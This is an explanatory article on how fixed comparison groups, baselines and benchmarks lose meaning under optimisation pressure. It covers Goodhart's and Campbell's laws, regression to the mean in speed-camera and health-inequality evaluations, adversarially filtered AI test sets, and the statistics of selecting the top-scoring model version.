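# How Fixed Comparison Groups Lose Their Meaning When They Become Targets: Benchmarks, Baselines and AI Safety Metrics

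## What is a comparison population, and why fix one?

A comparison population is the set of items, people, places, systems or past events against which someone measures a result. It stands for a target population, the wider set of cases that one wants to know about. The fifty questions on a school exam, for example, stand for all the reading or arithmetic that a pupil might have to do. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use sets of test questions, called benchmarks, in the same way, and governments do something similar with lists of districts or the accident figures of a chosen year. When people work to improve the measured result, or an AI system's training optimizes for it, the result can improve without any improvement in the target population.

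Statisticians would call many of these sets samples and keep the word "population" for the whole. A polling firm usually draws a new sample for each survey, whereas a comparison population is reused, often for years, and the people whose work it measures tend to know what is in it. The result it gives is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters.

Test items are probably the most familiar kind of comparison population. In an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each child's gain on an achievement test. The items on the final test were the comparison population, and the children's school learning in general was the target population. The psychologist Donald Campbell reported in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the contractors taught the children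 the answers to particular items on that test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal had been a better score on that one test.

A policy target may instead name places or people. If a government promises to reduce unemployment in forty listed districts, those districts represent all the country's depressed districts. People working without AI can also serve as a comparison population. A researcher who wants to know what AI adds to office work may time some staff with AI tools and others without. The staff without the tools represent how the work would go if nobody had them.

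The remaining common kind is a past incident rate. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and its governor, Abraham Ribicoff, ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. When deaths fell to 284 the next year, Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved 40 lives, a reduction of 12.3%. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, used the case to show how much such a claim depends on assumptions. Ribicoff was using a single year's deaths as an estimate of how many Connecticut would have had in 1956 without the crackdown.

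### Why the members stay the same

The simplest reason to fix a comparison population is that results from two dates are comparable only if they are measured against the same standard. A rise in the pass rate from 60% to 70% is not evidence of better teaching if the later exam was easier. A fixed baseline therefore keeps the same members or the same date, whereas maintainers update a moving baseline as the world changes.

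The other reason to fix a comparison group is that people may otherwise redraw it to make their results look better. Some American police departments, for example, were under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that they solve. Campbell, drawing on Jerome Skolnick's work, noted that officers could fail to record a complaint or delay recording it until they had solved the case. To use invented figures, a department that solves 60 of 200 complaints has a clearance rate of 30%. If it leaves 50 of the unsolved complaints off its books, the rate rises to 60 out of 150, or 40%, without any change in the detectives' work. Outsiders could hardly check, because there was no independent record of the complaints. Staff in employment offices had similar freedom to choose which cases to work on. When managers rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated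 on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

A programme's lack of a proper basis for comparison may be deliberate. Campbell thought that most administrators knew they had promised more than they could deliver, and so sensibly preferred evaluations whose outcome they could control. He thought the lack of a comparable base helped them keep that control. Fixing the comparison group's members in advance takes some of it away.

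Fixing the population also has a drawback, because people can get to know members that stay the same. Once a result matters, it comes under optimisation pressure, which is any process that keeps changes because they improve the measured result. Incentives can create this pressure, as they did in Texarkana. So can selection among competing products or the training of an AI system, even when nobody intends to game the result.

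### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change in how well the comparison population represents the target population. It can happen even when the comparison population's members stay the same.

A comparison group changes most visibly when its members change. The New Jersey negative income tax experiment paid supplements to poor families and compared them with a control group that received none. Over three years, 25.3% of the control group dropped out, compared with 6.5% of the group on the most generous terms. Campbell judged this gap large enough to make the payments appear to have effects even where they had none. He warned that the usual statistical adjustment, which uses people's scores from before the experiment, corrects too little.

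In other cases all the members stay, but being in the comparison changes them, so they no longer represent the target population. Suppose a specially equipped old people's home has too few places and allots them by lottery. The applicants who lose should show how people fare without the home. But if the home puts them on a waiting list, they may put off making other arrangements, and then they show only how people fare while waiting. Campbell's remedy was a lottery with three outcomes (admission, the waiting list and rejection), with only the rejected applicants serving as the control group. The items on the Texarkana test also stopped being representative. The coaching left them unchanged, but afterwards a right answer to one was no longer much of a sign that the child could answer others.

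Finally, the members can stay the same while the target population moves away from them. Central banks, for example, track monetary aggregates, which are totals of cash and certain types of deposit, meant to represent whatever people use to make payments. Each type is either in the total or out of it. The British economist Charles Goodhart (1992) observed in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s* that by the early 1990s building societies and other mortgage lenders were routinely offering payment services that had once belonged to commercial banks, and he saw no reason why investment funds should not follow. An official list could therefore stay unchanged while covering less and less of what people used to make payments. Goodhart found the all-or-nothing definitions increasingly hard to defend. He favoured indices that weight each asset by how much it resembles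 money, though he did not expect them to restore a stable link between money and incomes.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The behaviour of these same aggregates gave rise to the best-known statement of the problem. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for money growth to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the aggregate whose relationship with nominal income (total income in current prices) had been the most stable until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart acknowledges in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

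Charles Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a throwaway line, and by his own description it rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. The wording most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

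Goodhart described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities, money and income. Strathern's version is about the measure itself, omits "tend to", and covers any field in which somebody sets a target. It is harder to defend as a universal rule, though it is easier to remember.

The original case behind Goodhart's law also mixes at least three things: a reaction to the target, the choice of a measure with a flattering record, and a financial system that was changing anyway. A central bank that picks the monetary aggregate with the best record so far should expect a somewhat worse record afterwards, even if nobody reacts to the target, because of regression to the mean (the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again). In 1992, Goodhart mainly blamed financial innovation. Deregulation and competition had led banks to pay market rates of interest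 on many more deposits, which disrupted the old relation between money and spending. He added that economists had somewhat exaggerated the reliability of their first findings, and that the blame could not be divided accurately. Formal models of the law, developed much later, are meant to separate such mechanisms.

Campbell came to his law through the evaluation of social programmes. He was concerned with social indicators, the regular statistics, such as unemployment or crime rates, by which a public judges its government. *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, by Seidman and Couzens, quotes a 1969 passage in which he warned of "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once such figures came into public use. He stated the law in full in the 1976 paper. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures",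 and the more likely it is to distort and damage the activity it was supposed to track.

His "laws" contain two claims. The first, which is close to Goodhart's, is that pressure on an indicator corrupts the number. The second, which goes further, is that the pressure also corrupts the activity that the number measures. The clearance rate illustrates both. Leaving complaints unrecorded distorts the rate itself. But Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the rate, and he believed that many of the confessions were false. The pressure to improve the rate had therefore changed the sentences that people served.

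Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal. The most suggestive example comes from Chicago, where people trusted the census figures and were suspicious of the voting figures, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Voting and the census differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish a general law, but it does make it plausible that how a figure is used affects its reliability more than the formal safeguards around it. Campbell still thought that achievement tests might well be valuable indicators where teachers were aiming at general competence.

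### An identity for measured change

Neither law gives any help with a particular number. Someone who sees a 10-point gain wants to know how much of it to believe, and for that it is useful to split the gain into parts:

measured change = real change + selection effect + adaptation to the members + change in composition + change in recording

Real change is the change in the target population, as users defined that population when they chose the comparison population. The selection effect is the part of the measured change that comes from picking members with unusually bad (or good) starting results. Adaptation to the members is improvement in those items, people or places that does not carry over to the rest. A change in composition means that some members have left or joined, and a change in recording means that the same events are now recorded differently.

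Most of these terms have a counterpart in Campbell's 1969 list of nine rival explanations for an improvement that seems to follow from a reform. His "regression artifacts" are the selection effect. His "testing" includes the effect of publishing an indicator on its later readings, which is a form of adaptation. "Experimental mortality", the uneven loss of members, falls under composition, and "instrumentation", a change in the measuring device or the observers, falls under recording. Two of his other headings, outside events and changes that come simply with time, have no separate term because they can produce real change, though its cause is not the reform. Random fluctuation has no term either, and in a small group it will add noise to every term.

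To see how the sum works, suppose a ministry lists the 100 primary schools with the lowest pass rates in a national reading test and promises to improve them. The schools are all the same size and represent every school with a similar intake. The pass rate on the list rises from 40% to 50% in three years. An auditor works backwards from the published 50%, correcting for one distortion at a time.

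| Figure | Pass rate | What the drop from the line above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Published result after three years | 50% | |
| Including the pupils of four listed schools that have since closed, of whom 25% pass | 49% | Change in composition: 1 point |
| Counting absent pupils as failures, as schools did at the start | 48% | Change in recording: 1 point |
| On a new paper of equal difficulty that no teacher has seen | 45% | Adaptation to the members: 3 points |
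| Starting result on a second test, before the ministry had done anything | 42% | Real change: 3 points |
| Published result at the start | 40% | Selection effect: 2 points |

The real improvement is 3 points out of 10. To check that it holds for the target population, the auditor gives unseen papers of the same difficulty to schools with a similar intake that were never on the list, and finds that they have also gained 3 points. This confirms the figure, but it also casts doubt on whether the ministry caused the gain, since schools it did nothing for improved just as much. The identity separates real change from apparent change, but it doesn't show what caused the real change.

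The terms can be negative. If a police force starts to record complaints that it used to ignore, its crime figures will rise even if crime has not, so better recording can hide a real improvement. The sizes of the terms also depend a little on the order of the steps. If the auditor had restored the absent pupils before the closed schools, the two corrections might have been slightly different, but their total would have been the same. The sum leaves out any change in the target population itself. If the reading that children need has changed since the ministry drew up its list, the 3 points are correct only for the reading they needed three years ago.

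## Why does a group chosen for poor results seem to improve?

Part of the gain at the ministry's 100 schools, in the example above, was regression to the mean, because some of them were on the list only because they had just had an unusually bad year. Governor Ribicoff's crackdown likewise followed a record year for traffic deaths, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat in 1956 whatever the police did.

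Any measured result has a lasting part and a chance part. Suppose a stretch of road has a true average of m collisions per period. The number recorded in one period is X = m + e, where e is that period's luck. Across all sites, e averages zero. Among sites picked for a high X, the average of e is above zero, because bad luck helps a site get picked. In the next period m is unchanged, but e is a fresh draw and averages zero again, so the group's recorded average falls by the average value e had when the sites were picked.

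Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards*, gives an example from golf. On average, the ten players leading the Open after two rounds take about four more strokes per round in the last two. They are still excellent players, but the luck that helped put them at the top can't be expected to last.

The effect can be large even when all the sites are identical. Imagine 1,000 stretches of road, each of which can expect 5 collisions per period. If collisions happen independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events. The chance that a site records 9 or more is 6.8%, so about 68 sites will do so. In a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the counts that reach a threshold k have an average of

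λ × P(X ≥ k − 1) / P(X ≥ k)

which here is 5 × 0.1334 / 0.0681, or 9.8. Suppose the council puts up warning signs at these 68 sites. In the next period they will average 5 collisions, a fall of 49%, even if no driver ever looks at the signs. The other 932 sites, which averaged 4.65, will rise to 5, and the total for the whole network will stay the same. Anyone who looks only at the treated sites will see a great success.

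### Correcting the baseline

Real roads differ from one another, and a site with 9 collisions probably is more dangerous than average. The best estimate of its true rate then lies somewhere between its own count and the average for sites of its kind:

estimate = αμ + (1 − α)X, where α = 1 / (1 + μ/K)

Here X is the count at the site and μ is the count that a statistical model predicts for a site with its traffic, length and layout. K describes how alike such sites really are, with a larger K meaning more alike. The formula pulls extreme counts towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. The 1,000 identical sites are the limiting case, where K is infinite, α is 1, and the estimate is 5 whatever a site has recorded. If K were 1.92, a value that researchers have used for British roads, α would be 0.28 and a site with 9 collisions would get an estimate of 7.9, so most of its excess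 over 5 would be real.

When the prediction μ and the value of K come from data on other sites, the procedure is called empirical Bayes. In *Statistical Advice*, a paper for the Scottish camera programme, Maher (2013) applies it to a rural site that had 8 injury collisions in the three years before it had a camera and 10 in the eight years after.

1. A model fitted to roads unconnected with the cameras predicts 6.12 collisions for such a site in three years.
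2. With K at 1.92, the weight α comes to 0.24.
3. The corrected baseline is 0.24 × 6.12 + 0.76 × 8, or 7.55 collisions.
4. The later period is longer, but collisions were falling nationally. Taking both into account, the site could expect 2.19 times its baseline without a camera, which is 16.53.
5. It recorded 10, so the estimated effect of the camera is a reduction of 39.5%.

Without steps 1 to 3, the estimate would have been 43%. The correction is small because 8 collisions was not far above the prediction. At sites with a more extreme record, the correction can account for most of the apparent effect.

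Evaluators can also avoid the problem by collecting a new baseline after they choose the sites but before they treat them, so the luck that got the sites chosen doesn't affect the figures. Maher cites a study of 906 sites where treatment started at least six months after the period used for selection. The treatments seemed to have cut accidents by 43% when compared with the selection period, but by only 23% when compared with the interval between selection and treatment. Such delays are rare, and an authority that has just identified a dangerous road would find it hard to justify leaving it untreated for the sake of better statistics.

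### British speed cameras

In 2000 the British government let eight pilot areas recover the cost of speed cameras from the fines, and from 2001 it extended the scheme to other areas. The rules for choosing sites made regression to the mean very likely. According to *Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004), a new site needed at least 8 injury collisions per kilometre over the previous three years and at least 4 fatal or serious ones. Allsop notes in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (2010) that the years used to qualify a site often overlapped substantially with the years evaluators used as its baseline.

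The official four-year evaluation, *The national safety camera programme* by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, covered 38 areas up to March 2004. After allowing for the national trend, but not for selection, it estimated that the number of people killed or seriously injured at camera sites fell by 42% and the number of injury collisions by 22%. In Appendix H, Linda Mountain and Mike Maher tried to estimate the selection effect. The local partnerships that ran the cameras could supply enough data for only 216 urban sites, where correcting for selection greatly changed the estimated fall in fatal and serious collisions.

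| Sites in Appendix H | Fall after allowing for trend | Fall after allowing for trend and regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 52 fixed cameras | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| 164 mobile cameras | 51.6% | 17.6% |
| Overall, as Maher reports it | 50% | 19% |

The often-repeated account that a 50% benefit became 20% is therefore accurate for this subset, but it is not direct evidence about the other 4,000 or so sites. Maher also breaks down a total fall of 54% into 10 percentage points from trend, 34 from regression to the mean and 10 from the cameras. The two versions are compatible because trend and regression alone would have left 56 of every 100 baseline collisions, and 10 is 18% of 56.

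Richard Allsop, a professor of transport studies at University College London, accepted that regression to the mean had inflated the official figures, but he thought Appendix H had probably overcorrected them. Two-thirds of its fixed sites were in Staffordshire, where the number of people killed or seriously injured at camera sites had risen by 5.2% in the main analysis. He also doubted the mean towards which the method adjusted each site, which was the average for roads in six counties with the same speed limit, traffic, length and number of minor junctions. Engineers and police officers who knew the local roads had chosen the camera sites partly because they had a history of speed-related collisions, and Allsop found it hardly conceivable that such sites were otherwise typical. If their true average was higher than the model's, the correction attributed some of the cameras' effect to chance.

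Allsop looked for evidence that didn't depend on that choice. Four partnerships had data from the three years before the baseline, when their sites recorded 757 serious casualties or collisions. If the sites had followed the national trend, they would have recorded about 681 in the baseline years, but they recorded 910. Roughly a quarter of those 910 were therefore a temporary excess, which is good evidence that the selection effect was real and substantial.

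He also used the changes in speed. In many earlier studies, the number of people killed or seriously injured on a road had varied roughly with the cube of the average speed. Average speeds at fixed urban cameras fell by about 16%, and since 0.84³ is 0.59, the expected fall in these casualties is about 41%. At mobile urban sites, where speeds fell by only 3.5%, the same calculation gives 10%. Chance affects a speed survey much less than a count of a few collisions, because the survey covers many vehicles.

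From this evidence, Allsop judged that fixed urban cameras had reduced the number of people killed or seriously injured by 35–40%, and mobile ones by 15–30%. He estimated that all the cameras had prevented between 800 and 1,300 of these casualties in the year to March 2004. Gains and colleagues had put the figure at 1,745 a year. Allsop presents his ranges as judgements, but they still leave a substantial real effect.

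Other studies mostly agree that some reduction remained after correction, but they disagree about its size. At 62 fixed cameras on 30 mph roads, Mountain and colleagues found that a 34% fall in fatal and serious collisions shrank to 11% after correction, and they could not rule out that the true effect was zero. For all injury collisions, which are more numerous, they still found a 25% reduction, although 5 percentage points of it came from drivers taking other routes. Maher later estimated a 25% reduction in fatal and serious collisions across ten partnerships, very close to Allsop's result for the same data, but found no significant effect in London. Transport for London had announced a 58% fall in the number of people killed or seriously injured at its camera sites, but the number had fallen by the same percentage across the whole city over the same period.

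A comparison of whole road networks is less vulnerable because it includes the lucky sites along with the unlucky ones. An early trial in West London compared the area's trunk roads with those in the rest of the city. Allsop estimated that speed cameras reduced serious casualties by about 6.4% across the area's whole trunk network. This is far smaller than the reductions at camera sites, as expected when most of the network has no camera, but it cannot result from choosing the worst sites.

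### England's Spearhead Group

In public health, governments also choose places by their past results. In 2004 the Department of Health set itself the target of narrowing the gap in life expectancy between 70 English local authority areas, called the Spearhead Group, and the population as a whole by at least 10% by 2010. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling inequalities in life expectancy in areas with the worst health* (2010), an area in the group had to be in the worst fifth nationally in 1995–97 on at least three of five indicators: life expectancy for men, life expectancy for women, deaths before 75 from cancer, deaths before 75 from heart and circulatory disease, and an index of deprivation. The baseline for the target was also 1995–97.

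The department had used the same years to choose the areas and to measure their starting point, as the camera programme often did. The gap would therefore be expected to narrow a little by itself, though chance should matter much less in the death rates of a whole district than in a count of eight collisions. Instead, by 2006–08 the gap was 7% wider than at the start for men, at 2.1 years, and 14% wider for women, at 1.6 years. The National Audit Office concluded in July 2010 that the department would miss its target if current trends continued. If regression to the mean had any effect, it made the widening look smaller than it was.

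Seven years later, *Investigating the impact of the English health inequalities strategy* (Barr, Higgerson and Whitehead, 2017) reached a much more favourable conclusion. It compared different areas and used a different test of success.

| | Official assessment | Barr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 70 Spearhead areas, with 28% of the population | The most income-deprived authorities, with about 20% |
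| Basis of choice | Mostly poor health in 1995–97 | Proportion of people on low incomes or means-tested benefits |
| Compared with | England as a whole | The rest of England |
| Question | Is the gap 10% smaller than in 1995–97? | Did the trend in the gap change? |
| Finding | Wider by 2006–08 | Widening until 2003, then narrowing until 2012 |

Before the change in trend, the gap between the poorest authorities and the rest had grown by 0.57 months a year for men and 0.30 for women. Between 2004 and 2012 it shrank by 0.91 and 0.50 months a year. By 2012 it was 1.2 years smaller for men, and 0.6 for women, than if the old trend had continued. Barr and colleagues avoided using the Spearhead areas as their main group, partly because they saw a high risk of bias from regression to the mean. A group chosen by income has no built-in tendency to start with death rates that are high by chance, and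 researchers also usually define health inequality by income.

The choice of areas explains only part of the disagreement. The official assessment stopped at 2008, only two years after local health services started to concentrate on the Spearhead areas. Statisticians also revised the life expectancy figures after the 2011 census. In the revised, longer series, the Spearhead gap began to narrow from 2006, and the government met its 10% target for men but not for women. Barr and colleagues found that life expectancy in the Spearhead areas rose after 2005 by about three months more than the trend in deprived areas would explain. Regression to the mean should have shown up soon after 1997, so it is a poor explanation for a gain that started after 2005.

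Whether the strategy caused the improvement is less certain. Unemployment was low and public spending was rising while the gap narrowed, and Barr and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the trend would have changed without the strategy. They also chose the turning points, 2003 and 2012, because those dates fitted the data best.

Fixing the list stopped the department from dropping areas that were doing badly, as a fixed baseline should, and the bad news of 2010 was plain to see. But only 48% of the wards with the worst life expectancy were in a Spearhead area, so more than half could have improved or declined without affecting the areas' figures. An average for a whole authority also could not show whether its poorest neighbourhoods were catching up with the others. Barr and colleagues checked this separately for the most deprived authorities and found that the differences between neighbourhoods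 within them had shrunk.

An alternative would have been to redraw the list each year so that it always held the current worst fifth. Bad luck would then exaggerate the gap by about the same amount every year, so the exaggeration would largely cancel out of the trend. But no area could be sure of staying on the list long enough to plan around it.

### Tests built from earlier models' failures

AI developers often choose test questions much as engineers chose camera sites. They collect prompts that a current model handles badly and use them to test its successors. OpenAI did this for its Production Benchmarks, a set of safety tests.

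Suppose a model fails 50% of the time on the 10% of prompts that are its weak spots, and 1% of the time on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 5.9%. Testers run every prompt once and keep the ones it failed as a new test. Weak spots account for 5 of the 5.9 percentage points, so they make up about 85% of the new test. If the testers run the same model on this test, its failure rate will be 0.847 × 0.50 + 0.153 × 0.01, or 42.5%, even though it failed every one of these prompts the first time.

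A new model might have the same overall failure rate as the old one but unrelated weak spots. The prompts that the old model failed are then an ordinary sample for the new one, so it fails 5.9% of them. It looks about seven times as safe as the old model, although both are equally likely to fail in general use. By contrast, another successor might inherit the old weak spots but fail on them only a quarter of the time.

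| Model | Failures on all prompts | Failures on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, first run | 5.9% | 100% |
| Old model, second run | 5.9% | 42.5% |
| New model with unrelated weak spots | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Successor with the old weak spots half cured | 3.4% | 21.3% |

The successor is the safest model in the table, but it does much worse on this test than the new model that is no safer than the old one.

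The fall from 100% to 42.5% is ordinary regression to the mean, and testers can remove it by running the old model again and using the second result as the baseline. The further fall to 5.9% occurs because the testers picked prompts that were hard for one particular model, and repeat runs can't make those prompts representative of what is hard for another. Real models share some weak spots, so an equally unsafe new model would usually land between 5.9% and 42.5%.

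Chance affects the results of a single run more on some tests than on others. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested three models on 30 random questions from each of several benchmarks, giving each model ten attempts at every question. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, only 7% of the questions had mixed results, meaning that at least one model answered correctly in between 10% and 90% of its attempts. On Omni-MATH, a harder mathematics test, 70% did. The samples were small and the benchmarks tested ability, but the results make it plausible that a list of one-time failures can contain many items that the same model would often get right.

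Evidence that filtering lowers some models' scores more than others' goes back to a much weaker generation of systems. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied AFLite, a method that uses one model, the adversary, to find and remove easy items. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of random subsets of the items, discards the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few more drop out. The researchers filtered four language tests with each of 18 adversaries and ran all 18 models on what was left.

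The filtered tests were harder. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. But the models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary. All but the very weakest dropped several places when the adversary shared their underlying model, and none rose.

Phang and colleagues suggest that some of the instability arises because all the scores are close to the level of guessing, where a few answers either way can reorder the list. That would explain why ranks shuffle in general, but hardly why models so consistently lose places on tests filtered with their own base model. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to measure a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

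They also found that the five people who labelled each MNLI item had agreed less often on the items that survived the filter. Some of these items may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. A model that gives a sensible answer to a mislabelled question is marked wrong, so a filter that keeps the items models fail will also collect mistakes in the test.

Recent models show a similar dependence on the filter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal multiple-choice test whose developers wanted items that nobody could answer from the options alone. They removed items until one model, Haiku 4.5, scored only 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, then got 51.5% of the remaining items right, also without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 may be better at spotting clues in the options, so selection may not explain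 the whole difference. Most of the other models gained almost nothing from the options once the researchers had allowed for habits such as nearly always choosing A. The filter had therefore worked against many models, but its developers could not have learned from Haiku's score that it would fail against GPT-5.6.

The best-known test built with such a filter is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created it to replace tests on which leading models already scored above 90%. Subject experts wrote the questions, each with a single answer that a grader could check and that a quick internet search would not turn up. Before submission, each question went to several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models could answer it. Reviewers with graduate training gave feedback on the remaining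 questions, and then the organisers and expert reviewers decided which to accept.

Leading models did badly on the finished exam, which Phan and colleagues took as a sign of a large gap between AI and human experts. The filter created some of that gap for the models used in it, because it kept only questions they had got wrong. Later models have scored far higher. Much of that is real progress, but new models also start with an advantage over those used to choose the questions. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. If the private questions passed through the same filter, the organisers cannot use them to measure the filter's effect. They would need questions of the same standard that no model had screened.

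## How does optimisation separate the score from what it measures?

Luck made the worst roads look more dangerous than they were, and it inflates the top score in the same way when a developer tries many versions of an AI model and keeps the one that scores highest. Luck isn't the only problem. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and the goal behind it.

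They call the effect of luck regressional Goodhart. A company that tests 1,000 versions of a model on the same 500 questions and releases the top scorer has selected for both quality and a lucky match with those questions. No choice of measure avoids this completely, because every inexact measure contains some error to select for.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favours cases outside the range where the measure has been checked. Suppose people have compared a fixed set of chatbot answers, none over 300 words, and have usually preferred the longer one because it was more complete. A developer who then rewards length may end up with answers of 2,000 words, for which the comparisons provide no evidence. The rule may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line drawn through a short piece of a curve, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. The relationship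 between wind speed and height, for instance, changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure by some means other than advancing the goal. Pupils' results on two tests usually agree, partly because test-taking skills help with both. If a teacher drills those skills, scores go up, but a high score on one test probably becomes a weaker guide to the score on the other. If the teacher alters the marks on one test, they no longer predict the other score at all. This kind of failure can occur even if the original measurement was correct. Someone who builds windmills on a windy site may have measured the wind correctly, but a large number of windmills will slow it.

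Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. The Texarkana contractors wanted the payment for higher scores, so they taught the items on the fixed test. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The reward created the motive in that story, but a software firm that knows which benchmark its customers consult can tune its product to that benchmark even if nobody offers it a reward.

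These effects often occur together, but it is useful to tell them apart because they need different remedies. In the identity for measured change, regressional Goodhart is the selection effect. The others mostly add to adaptation, although altered marks are a change in recording. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, since a statistician can correct for it with Bayes' rule. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the score and what it measures can change sharply.

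### How much of the winner's lead is real?

The correction for luck is simple when quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let a candidate's score be S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is an error that is independent of Q and averages zero. Let μ be the average quality of all the candidates. Then

expected quality of a candidate with score s = μ + (s − μ) × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

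where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of quality from score, which is the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. Since E is independent of Q, the covariance is just var(Q), and the variance of S is the sum of the two variances. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula for normal errors and show that it is nearly right for any error that stays within narrow limits. It is the same kind of shrinkage that Maher applied to collision counts.

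Suppose the 1,000 versions would on average get 70% of all possible questions right, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On a test of 500 questions, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), also about 2 points. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and on average half of any version's lead over the mean is real. The best of 1,000 normally distributed scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 79%, but its true level will be about 74.6%. The search was still worthwhile because it found a version 4.6 points better than average, but the developer would be wrong to announce a gain of 9 points.

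If the versions differed by a standard deviation of only 1 point, a fifth of the lead would be real, and the winner would score about 77% with a true level of 71.4%. Small differences at the top of a crowded leaderboard can therefore be mostly luck. Luck matters a little less in practice than in this calculation, because every version answers the same questions. An easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which version wins.

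The real share of a lead can also shrink as a test ages. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark score as quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise, with the noise divided by the benchmark's validity. In their model, an item adds most to validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. It adds less if developers have tuned models to it or it appeared in models' training data. If validity halves, the variance of the noise quadruples, and the real share of a lead in the first example above would fall from a half to a fifth. Esposito and Zhang assume this relationship and don't estimate it from data, so these figures are only illustrative.

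As long as the selection formula holds, a higher score always means higher expected quality, although luck of this kind makes the gain look larger than it is.

### When rare errors take over

Errors aren't always this regular. Suppose that one version in 1,000 happens to trigger a flaw in the scoring program that adds 20 points regardless of the version's quality, and that everything else is as in the first example.

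| Versions tried | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Winner's average true advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.9 points |

Beyond a hundred or so versions, more searching makes the result worse, because the winner is increasingly likely to have the flaw, and versions with the flaw are of average quality. A search over 10,000 versions would find about ten with the flaw and could at least pick the best of them. But if rarer flaws added even more points, a longer search would find those too, and the winner's quality would drop back towards the average.

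An error like this has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. (A percentage score can't exceed 100, so it can't have a true heavy tail, but it can behave as if it did over the range that matters.) *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for errors that are independent of quality. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, then as the selection threshold rises, the expected quality of the candidates above it returns to the average of all candidates, which is no better than a random pick. If the chance of a large error instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. The results differ because a heavy-tailed error can produce an extreme score by itself, whereas a light-tailed one must be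 combined with high quality.

Heavy tails also make the best score climb faster as the number of attempts grows. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives this for gains that follow a Pareto distribution, a common heavy-tailed model, with exponent α. The typical best of K attempts grows in proportion to K^(1/α). If α is 3, going from 10 attempts to 10,000 makes the best gain about ten times as large, compared with 2.5 times for a normal distribution. A steep climb may therefore indicate heavy tails, but it doesn't show whether they are in the error or the quality.

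Stricter selection can even reduce quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies candidates whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and whose errors follow a power law, such as a Pareto distribution. As selection gets stricter, average quality first rises and then falls back to where it started. Among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower quality. This is because poor candidates need larger errors to pass the threshold, and under a power law, errors that exceed a higher minimum also exceed it by more on average.

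El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have a power-law tail. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, taking fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. If the errors were normal instead, a correlation of 0.99 would leave the score informative until selection reached about one candidate in 50 billion. The strict rule depends on quality having a ceiling, however. In one example with a very small error, selection would become harmful at around the top one in 256 if quality had a ceiling, but only at about one in four million if quality had its own power-law tail, thinner than the error's.

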